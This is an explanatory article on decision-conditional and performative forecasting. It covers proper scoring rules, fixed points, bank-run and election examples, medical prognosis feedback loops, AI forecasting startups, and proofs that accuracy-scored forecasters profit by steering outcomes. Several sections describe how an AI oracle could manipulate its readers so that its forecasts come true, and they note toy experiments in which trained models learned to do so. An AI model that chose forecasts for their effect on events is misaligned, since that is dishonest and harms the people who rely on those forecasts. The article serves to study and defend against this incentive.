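# Decision-conditional forecasting and self-fulfilling predictions by AI systems

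## When a forecast can change its own outcome

The standard theory of forecasting assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it describes. That is a fair assumption for rain and eclipses, but not for prices, elections and epidemics, which depend on people who read forecasts. The difficulty grows when a forecast is meant to guide a decision, for instance by estimating how likely a project is to succeed under each of two plans, because such a forecast is useful only if it influences what happens next. Making one forecast for each available decision is called decision-conditional forecasting. Sociologists and economists worked on parts of the problem in the 1940s and 1950s. AI safety researchers have returned to it because a system trained to forecast accurately may come to score well by shaping events.

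A published forecast of a bank run can help cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a newspaper that prints an AI system's estimate of the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the newspaper prints 5 percent, most depositors leave their savings where they are. If it prints 80 percent, many withdraw their money for fear that the cash will run out, and these withdrawals can themselves make the bank fail. The failure then counts as a success in the forecaster's record. Under the formula the paper chose for how readers respond, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be exactly right once printed. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these forecasts, even though the choice matters to depositors.

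A prediction can change its own outcome only if somebody treats it as credible, somebody acts on it, and the action affects the thing predicted. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* complicates the last condition. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or may mark the same essay more generously. Generous marking changes only the measurement, but a forecaster whose record depends on the marks gets the same credit in both cases.

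### Scoring rules and honest reports

To pay a forecaster for accuracy, a client needs a scoring rule, which turns the forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Let p be the reported probability of a yes-or-no event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two rules recur throughout the literature:

- The Brier score is −(p − y)², the squared error with a minus sign in front.
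- The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Under both, zero is the best possible score. The forecaster does not know y in advance, so it has to go by the expected score, the average over the two outcomes weighted by q, the probability that it actually believes. For the Brier score this comes to

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the report cannot change it. The term −(p − q)² is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes the expected score. The logarithmic score gives the same result because the slope of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report maximizes the expected score, and *strictly proper* if only the honest report does.

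It is easy to write down a rule that lacks this property. Suppose the client simply pays the forecaster the probability it had placed on whatever happened. For a forecaster that believes the event has probability 0.25, the three rules compare as follows:

| Report p | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected payment under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | minus infinity | 0.75 |
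| 0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.56 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.4375 | −1.11 | 0.375 |

The simple rule pays most for a report of 0, so it pushes a forecaster with a mild opinion into an extreme one.

Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief q expects a score of −q(1 − q). Plotted against q, this is a convex curve that equals zero at both ends and has a minimum of −0.25 when q is one half. If the forecaster believes q but reports p, its expected score is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent never rises above the curve, so misreporting never raises the expected score. Every proper scoring rule comes from some convex curve in this way. Because the Brier curve is lowest at one half, an honest forecaster expects a higher score for a near-certain event than for a toss-up. This is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence which kind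 of event it faces.

All of this assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, stated this condition in a 1956 paper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes his assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event". The assumption was easy to accept in his example of weather forecasting, because a forecast does not affect whether it rains. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a weatherman whose fee depended on the probabilities he gave and the actual weather, and asking what fee would induce him to give his real probabilities.

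### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A *performative forecast* affects the probability of the outcome it predicts. The true probability q depends on the forecast p, so q = f(p), where the function f describes how the world responds to the forecast. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which p = f(p), meaning that it equals the true probability once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty because, if f(p) may be far from p, a reader can conclude nothing from p about what will happen.

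Many writers also call a fixed point a self-fulfilling forecast, although the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase, used it more narrowly. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells the story of the fictional Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money and made the rumour true. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, whereas a public prediction about human affairs becomes part of the situation. In his account, the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes behaviour that makes it come true. A fixed point need not begin as a false belief. If a bank has a 90 percent chance of a run anyway, and publishing that figure changes nobody's mind, the forecast is a fixed point but not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. In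 a footnote, he described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in such a way that the forecast fails. *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, in its chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), lists later names for these effects, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Two formulas from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) show how differently the world can respond. Write r for the probability the event would have if nobody published a forecast. Under *drift*, the truth moves towards the forecast:

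f(p) = αp + (1 − α)r,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the pull. Inflation is the standard example. As long as α is below 1, the only fixed point is r, the figure that would have been right without publication. At α = 1 every forecast whatsoever comes true.

Under *reversion*, a confident forecast pushes the truth back towards one half:

f(p) = ½ψ + (1 − ψ)r, with ψ = 4(p − ½)².

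This might describe an election favourite whose supporters stay at home because they think the race is over. Suppose r is 0.9. If a forecaster publishes 90 percent, ψ is 0.64 and the candidate's true chance drops to about 64 percent, making the forecast self-defeating. A correct forecast still exists. Solving p = f(p) gives about 78 percent, which remains accurate after voters react to it.

### When a public forecast can be correct

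Two papers in 1954, one by Herbert Simon and one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, examined whether such a figure always exists. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern had described the problem in 1928, and Simon said he had learned of it from Friedrich Hayek. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. They and Simon concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the quantity is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

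*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents Simon's argument in a form that needs only a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 1. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome of each forecast. The curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point forecast and outcome agree. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

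"Unbroken" is an important condition. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always works, and doing nothing always leads to many cases. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, while any forecast at or below one half makes it 1, so no forecast can be correct. Decision makers who act on thresholds routinely produce such jumps, so the exception matters more for forecasts that guide decisions than it did for Simon's election polls.

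Even when a correct public prediction exists, it may be hard to find. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that finding it requires knowing the response function, including how far people will believe the prediction. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

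More than one forecast can be correct. There is exactly one correct forecast if changing the forecast always changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction of that amount. The bank's depositors do not meet this condition. In the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues, when the forecast risk is around 60 percent, an extra point of forecast risk adds about 1.2 points of real risk. Palacio-Vera attributes bank runs to people who do whatever they expect others to do, and finds that if everyone behaves this way, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even where no correct private prediction is possible. A forecaster making such a public prediction comes close to choosing the outcome.

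### Two routes of influence

In the bank case the forecast acts on the event directly. A forecast can also act through the decision maker's choice when the forecaster supplies a *conditional forecast*, which is a set of forecasts with one for each action the decision maker might take. Suppose that action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, and that a decision maker who wants success will take whichever action has the better forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such a target *forecast-invariant*, meaning that the probabilities of the outcomes given the action do not depend on the forecast. But the forecast does determine which action the decision maker takes, and so which of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, scores the accurate forecast for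 it, and never checks the false one for action 1.

Conditioning on the action solves the epidemic puzzle. "Many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is a correct conditional forecast, whichever course the policy makers then choose. But conditioning does not guarantee that forecasters score best by being honest. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scoring rules in general fail to elicit correct forecasts even when the target is forecast-invariant. Some targets are not forecast-invariant. Suppose a board publishes a forecast that a project will probably fail, then approves the project anyway and leaves its discouraged staff to carry it out. The forecast has lowered the project's chances directly, without changing the decision.

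### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

In Merton's parable, the rumour fulfils itself by accident, without anyone needing to profit from the bank's collapse. Part of the damage is that the accident looks like insight, because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof". *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* develops the same complaint, arguing that self-fulfilling predictions tend to escape scrutiny because people rarely look for mistakes in predictions that came true.

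Paying or training a forecaster according to its score can give it an incentive to influence the outcome. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecaster has an expected score of −q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the event, so if its forecast can change q, it gains by moving q towards 0 or 1. It can have this incentive without any ill will towards the bank. The report with the best expected score, after counting its own effect on the outcome, is the *performatively optimal* report. This report need not be a fixed point, and it may bring about an outcome that nobody wanted.

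The question is more pressing for AI systems. One proposal for getting useful work out of very capable systems at lower risk is the *oracle*, an AI that makes predictions but does not autonomously pursue goals in the world. A proper scoring rule seems the obvious objective for an oracle, and developers already use one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. They explicitly assume that one can ascribe beliefs to such a system. If so, an oracle whose answers people read is a performative forecaster. Palacio-Vera doubted that public forecasters would ever know the response function well enough to find the correct prediction, but a system with superhuman knowledge of its readers might learn the function well enough to exploit it. Even an oracle that reported only fixed points could leave the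 newspaper with a choice between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally have such systems not consider influencing the world at all. Failing that, they would want the systems to choose good fixed points over bad ones.

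## Cases where predictions changed what happened

To show that a prediction changed an outcome, a researcher must compare people who received it with people who received a different prediction or none. Showing that the predictor had an incentive to cause the change also requires knowing how it was paid, trained or selected. Experiments and medical models provide plenty of evidence that predictions change outcomes, but there is much less evidence that predictors had an incentive to change them.

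### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in 1969. A predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two, and uses that forecast to decide what to put in one of the boxes before the person chooses. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned this into a game for real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The researchers told players that the prediction was already final, but not what it was or how accurate the AI had been.

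Whatever Box B holds, taking both boxes earns a player a dollar more than taking only Box B. A player may still take only Box B, reasoning that if the AI predicts choices well, those who do so usually find it full. If the AI is right with probability p, this reasoning favours taking only Box B when 3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

The first three studies compared the AI with other ways of filling the box. The third used written scenarios with the same structure instead of boxes, such as deciding whether to decline a job interview because another employer has predicted whether the candidate will keep looking.

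| Study | Participants | Who or what decided the contents | Share giving up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Random picker wheel | 26.0% |
| | | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 | 601 | Random generator | 15.3% |
| | | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| 3 | 303 | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Compared with always taking both boxes, giving up the dollar cost players 10.7 percent of their earnings if the AI always predicted one box, and 42.9 percent if it always predicted two. The second study included a chatbot that asked eight rounds of personal questions and then claimed to know what the player would do, but this conversation made no measurable difference. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the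 AI, so the effect is not limited to machines.

Players in the second study guessed, on average, that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time, although nobody had given them evidence of its accuracy. Since 62 percent is below two thirds, a player with the average belief who cared only about expected earnings should have taken both boxes under either kind of reasoning. Players who took one box did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than players who took both did. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy is not enough to explain the choice, and that one-boxers also treat their own action as evidence of what the AI had already predicted.

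A fourth study, with 201 people, repeated the game for five rounds and revealed the result after each. The AI always predicted one box for about half of the players and two boxes for the rest. Among players facing the two-box prediction, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6 percent by the last round, so the AI was right for about 69 percent of them. The other players' behaviour stayed roughly stable. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, and someone who saw only its record might have concluded that it was learning.

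Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A player who repeatedly finds Box B empty has good reason to start taking the guaranteed dollar, no matter why it is empty, and the study had no control group in which the box was empty by chance. Even so, the final 30.6 percent was double the 15.3 percent in the random groups of the second study, so the AI still had influence after five failed predictions. The AI followed a fixed script and gained nothing by being right, so it had no incentive to use that influence.

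### Handing out predictions at random

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a much older experiment that also used arbitrary predictions. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified certain pupils who were about to bloom intellectually. The researchers had actually picked about 20 percent of the children at random. Eight months later, these children had gained significantly more on the same IQ test than their classmates. Because the choice was random, the difference must have come from how teachers responded to the prediction. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects. Rosenthal and Jacobson issued the predictions to measure their influence, and nobody scored them for accuracy.

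Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this design into a general test that an organisation can run before it trains a model. A coin toss assigns one of two predictions to each case, and the organisation compares the outcomes. Suppose the event follows one prediction with probability a and the other with probability b. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed for each prediction is about

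N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

If the two rates are 50 and 25 percent, N is 29. If they are 50 and 45 percent, it is 767. The formula gives the size at which the expected difference just reaches significance, so a study that small would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting a modest influence therefore takes a large experiment, and in medicine a randomly assigned prognosis could deprive a patient of a useful treatment. This is one reason so much of the medical argument relies on mathematics and hypothetical cases.

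### A prognosis that decides who gets treated

Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for those with the best prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a policy can harm patients while the model appears to work as well as before, or better. Its example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

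In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. At first it gives everyone radiotherapy, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. A model trained on these results correctly predicts survival rates of 60 and 40 percent. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 percent. The slow group still gets radiotherapy, which does nothing for them, while the fast group no longer gets it, and only 20 of them survive instead of 40.

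| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the standard measure of *discrimination*, a model's ability to tell patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The change raises the AUC from 0.60 (0.36 plus half of 0.48) to 0.71 (0.50 plus half of 0.42), so the model looks better even though twenty more people have died.

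The rise in AUC does not depend on these particular numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider two groups of patients at a hospital that previously treated everyone alike, with a treatment that lowers neither group's chance of survival. They prove that reserving the treatment for the group with the better forecast can never reduce the AUC. Outcomes change only for the group that loses treatment, and they move further from the other group's. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

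A model can also appear to fail because acting on its predictions helped patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 percent of a high-risk group and 20 percent of a low-risk group would have heart attacks. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give it preventive drugs, which lower its rate to 20 percent. Both groups now have the same rate, so the model's AUC drops to 0.5, the same as random guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it even though its use was preventing heart attacks.

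*Calibration* is a more informative check. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a forecast of 40 percent, 40 percent survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20 percent of those patients now survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after deployment, it has either changed no treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. They add that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination. Retraining may also hide the miscalibration. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20 percent, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and survival stays at 20 percent. The new forecast is a fixed point and is perfectly calibrated, but the new records don't show that treatment would double these patients' chance of survival.

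The paper uses no patient data, so it shows that such harm can happen but doesn't measure how often. Its assumptions are also narrow, with a single two-valued patient characteristic and a uniform earlier policy. It describes the safest check as a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

Training did not reward the model in the example for causing deaths, because its makers fitted it to records from before anyone used it. Selection could reward this harm if a hospital tried several models and kept the one with the highest AUC after deployment. The hospital would then favour the harmful model, even though nobody had designed it to do harm.

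### Errors that raise no alarm

King and Mertens show how self-fulfilling predictions escape scrutiny by imagining police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to each predicted hotspot. They record more crime simply because more of them are looking, so at the end of the month the forecasts seem to have been good. Another captain changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. She finds no link between forecast and crime, and starts to suspect the software. King and Mertens call the mistakes in the first precinct, which its captain has no chance to discover, "errors without error signals".

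The false success can then reinforce itself. The captain who sent extra officers will trust the forecasts more next month, and if the analysts add her crime figures to their data, the software will learn the pattern that her patrols created.

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, uses real data to compare two hypothetical policies that differ in whether anyone would notice the error. In data from Pittsburgh, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk, more of them would die, and people would notice that the forecasts were wrong. Swiss records show that workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective job training courses,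 although they stood to benefit most. If an employment office reserved those places for workers with better prospects, its forecasts of long-term unemployment for the others would come true, and it might conclude that nothing could have helped them.

If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient because tests predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction is correct, whether or not the patient could have recovered. King and Mertens argue that a run of such cases gives no information about the quality of the test, although doctors may well become more confident in it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to every patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, it may never notice that improvements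 in the technique would now save some of them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have shaped, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This can work only as long as some doctors disregard the prediction, and the more closely a hospital follows its model, the fewer such patients there are to learn from.

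### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

The models in these medical and policing examples each do one narrow job, but AI systems that answer general questions about future events have improved quickly, and their forecasts now reach people who make large decisions. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus announced that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting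 startup Preseen, reports the July finding but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

Much less is known about forecasts of what would happen under a particular decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article believed that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but nobody had yet measured the current gap. Forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts.

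Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, a cofounder of Preseen said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a British startup, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has also worked for the British government. The low price of AI forecasts makes much wider use likely. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

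There is little evidence that these forecasts have changed anything. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because customers use it when they trade. His estimate comes from a company that sells forecasts, and neither newspaper reports any measured effect on prices, policies or events.

AI forecasting startups train their systems in a way that gives little reward for influencing events. According to Hindustan Times, they show their AI a snapshot of past data, ask it about events that have since happened, and adjust it based on the results. Its forecasts cannot alter those events because they are already over. In live betting, however, a trader can profit from a forecast that helps bring about the event they bet on. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi wherever its AI's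 forecast differs from the market price, and it gained 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September 2026. That gain is evidence of accuracy, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the forecasts influenced the events.

None of these cases shows a deployed system choosing its forecasts for their effect on the outcome, although trained models have learned to exploit this kind of influence in toy experiments. A track record alone could not show whether a system does this, because a forecast chosen for its effect can come true just as an honest one can. An investigator would also need to know what the system predicts when it has no reason to expect anyone to act on the answer.

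## Why accuracy scores reward influencing the outcome

A forecaster can raise its expected score by predicting an event more accurately or, if it can influence the event, by making the event easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues study this incentive with a simple model. The forecaster reports a probability p, and the event then has probability f(p). The forecaster knows the response function f, but the client does not. The client pays the forecaster according to a proper scoring rule. If S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when the event has probability q, the forecaster's expected score is S(p, f(p)).

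### Two ways to raise a score

Under the Brier rule, the forecaster's expected loss, which is its expected score with the sign reversed, is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the squared error of the report, and the second is the variance of the outcome. A forecaster can reduce the first term by reporting more accurately, but it can reduce the second only by influencing the outcome. Boeken and colleagues apply the same split to proper scoring rules in general. Under the logarithmic score, the second term is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They propose rewarding the forecaster based only on an estimate of the error term.

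The convex curve behind every proper scoring rule shows why the incentive is so general. Write G for the height of this curve, an honest forecaster's expected score, and g for its slope. Since a report of p earns the height of the tangent at p, the expected score with influence is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

The slope g(p) equals the payment for report p if the event happens minus the payment if it doesn't, so it measures the forecaster's financial stake in the event. Under the Brier rule it is 2p − 1. A forecaster that reported 0.9 earns 0.8 more if the event happens than if it doesn't, and one that reported 0.1 earns 0.8 more if it doesn't happen.

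*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post on which the paper is based, proves that an honest forecaster would always expect a higher score if the event's probability were more extreme in at least one direction. Suppose that a report of p scores at least as high if the event happens as if it doesn't. Its expected score is then at least as high on a likelier event, with probability p′, as on the original one. Because the rule is strictly proper, an honest report of p′ has a higher expected score on the likelier event than a report of p does. Honest forecasting therefore has a higher expected score on the likelier event than on the original one. If p scores higher when the event doesn't happen, the same argument shows that honest forecasting has a higher expected score on every less likely event.

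The scoring rule determines which outcome a forecaster has reason to bring about. The Brier score treats the two outcomes alike, so it favours whichever outcome the forecaster can make more nearly certain. If the client adds a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens, the rule remains strictly proper because a forecaster without influence cannot affect the bonus. But a forecaster with influence has a reason to make the event happen. The post includes this modified Brier score among its examples, but describes it only by its curve, G(p) = p².

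A reader of the post asked whether a rule could score honest forecasters equally for all events, which would make the curve flat. Such a rule would remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome, but it would also remove the incentive for accuracy, because a flat curve has the same tangent everywhere and every report would get the same score.

### An event that responds slightly to its forecast

Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.30 if the forecast is 0.30, and that each point added to or taken from the forecast moves the true probability by 0.2 points in the same direction. The response function is

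f(p) = 0.30 + 0.2(p − 0.30),

and its only fixed point is 0.30. Substituting f(p) into the expected Brier loss gives 0.24 − 0.28p + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233. The figures below are calculations for this illustration and do not come from the literature.

| Report | True probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
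| 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.0001 | 0.2092 | 0.2093 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |

The honest report of 0.30 does not get the best expected score, because a slightly lower report reduces variance by more than it increases squared error. Lowering the report to 0.29 adds about 0.00006 in squared error and removes about 0.0008 in variance. Squared error rises faster as the report moves further from 0.30, so lowering the report below 0.233 no longer improves the score.

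The post explains the same effect with a betting market. A trader who has bought many claims that pay $1 if a candidate wins wants that candidate to win. Suppose the trader owns 100 of these claims and the candidate's chance is 60 percent. If buying one more claim for 62 cents would generate enough excitement to raise the chance to 61 percent, the trader expects to lose a cent on the new claim and gain a dollar on the old ones. The last price the trader will pay is therefore higher than its actual estimate of the candidate's chance. Since maximizing a proper score is equivalent to trading in such a market, a forecaster has the same reason to report too high a probability.

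In the example, the forecaster gains 0.0027, or about 1.3 percent of its loss. If the event's probability changes linearly with the forecast, with slope α and fixed point p*, the gain is α²(1 − 2p*)²/(4(1 − 2α)), provided that α is below one half and the best report lies between 0 and 1. Halving the slope to 0.1 cuts the gain to 0.0005. Weak influence therefore creates a very weak incentive, which a small penalty for inaccuracy could largely offset. When influence is stronger, with a slope of 0.5, the best report is 0, even though the event then happens 15 percent of the time.

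Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, which came a year before the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, analysed such a penalty. In his model the client may audit the forecaster. The chance of catching a misreport rises with its squared distance from r, the probability the event would have had without a forecast, and a forecaster that is caught pays a fine c. Under drift, where the truth moves towards the forecast, the best report for the Brier score is

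r + α(2r − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. With r = 0.30, α = 0.2 and no fine, this gives 0.233 again. A fine of 1 raises the report to 0.275, and a fine of 10 raises it to 0.296. Chan proves that no finite fine makes r itself the best report unless r is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan's standard of honesty works better under drift, where r is a fixed point and a forecaster that reports r is therefore also accurate. In the election where voters stay at home if the favourite's lead looks safe, r was 0.9 but the correct public forecast was about 0.78, so Chan's audit would punish the correct forecast. Without an audit, the Brier score is highest for a report of about 0.70, after which the favourite's true chance is about 0.83. Understating the favourite's chance brings more supporters to the polls and makes the result easier to predict.

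### Choosing a panic at the bank

For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the readers' response is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at the three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The paper does not use the example to find the best report, but the formula is enough to calculate it:

| Forecast of a run | True probability of a run | Squared error | Variance | Expected Brier loss |
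|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.0027 | 0.0753 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0.0511 | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets the lowest loss by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946. Among reports that keep a run unlikely, the best is about 0.03, but its loss is almost 50 percent higher. If the forecaster had to choose among the fixed points, it would reject 0.6 and be indifferent between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run.

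The forecaster announces that a run is certain partly because the Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast by at most 1. Under the logarithmic score, that announcement brings an infinite loss if the run doesn't happen, so certainty is never the best report while some doubt remains. The best report is then about 0.97, and the true probability of a run is about 0.94. The logarithmic score makes the forecaster's report more cautious, but it still rewards a forecast that causes nearly the same panic.

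Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score never ranks a fixed point highest if it is a weighted average of other fixed points. This excludes 0.6, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the result also holds for forecasts with many outcomes. A client could use this preference deliberately by adding a bonus of 1 whenever the bank avoids a run. The best report then becomes about 0.02, and the true risk about 0.08. But the client must know in advance which outcome is good, and the report still understates the risk by a factor of four.

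### Why optimal reports are almost never accurate

These examples might be special cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues ask how common the problem is. They first prove that no strictly proper score avoids it. The proof starts with any such score, any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, and a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. In that world, some other probability p′ has a higher expected score than p*, so the forecaster prefers to report p′. Tilting the response line very slightly around p* makes p* the only fixed point. The expected score of p′ changes only slightly and still exceeds that of p*, although p′ is no longer accurate.

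This proof relies on a forecaster with almost total influence. A more general result comes from the slope of the expected score, which is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term is the benefit of moving the report towards the truth, and the second is the benefit of moving the truth. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the fixed point can be the best report only if the second is zero too. That happens only if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome at that point (under the Brier score, when the forecast is exactly one half) or if a small change in the forecast does not affect the outcome's probability there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that either condition holds with probability zero if f is a smooth function picked at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, for forecasts over any number of outcomes.

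The "almost never" theorem assumes that a forecast nearly always has some influence, so it does not contradict the classical result for weather forecasts. It also excludes forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. If a forecaster predicts certain failure and the prediction makes failure certain, the forecast is perfectly accurate and gets the best possible score. The theorem gives no minimum size for the error, which could be a hundredth of a percentage point.

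### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of the best report is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p).

The forecaster's error is at most its influence on the outcome multiplied by its stake in the outcome, divided by how sharply the score punishes mistakes. This follows from the slope of the expected score, because at the report that maximizes that score, the benefit of moving closer to the truth cannot exceed the benefit the forecaster gets from its influence.

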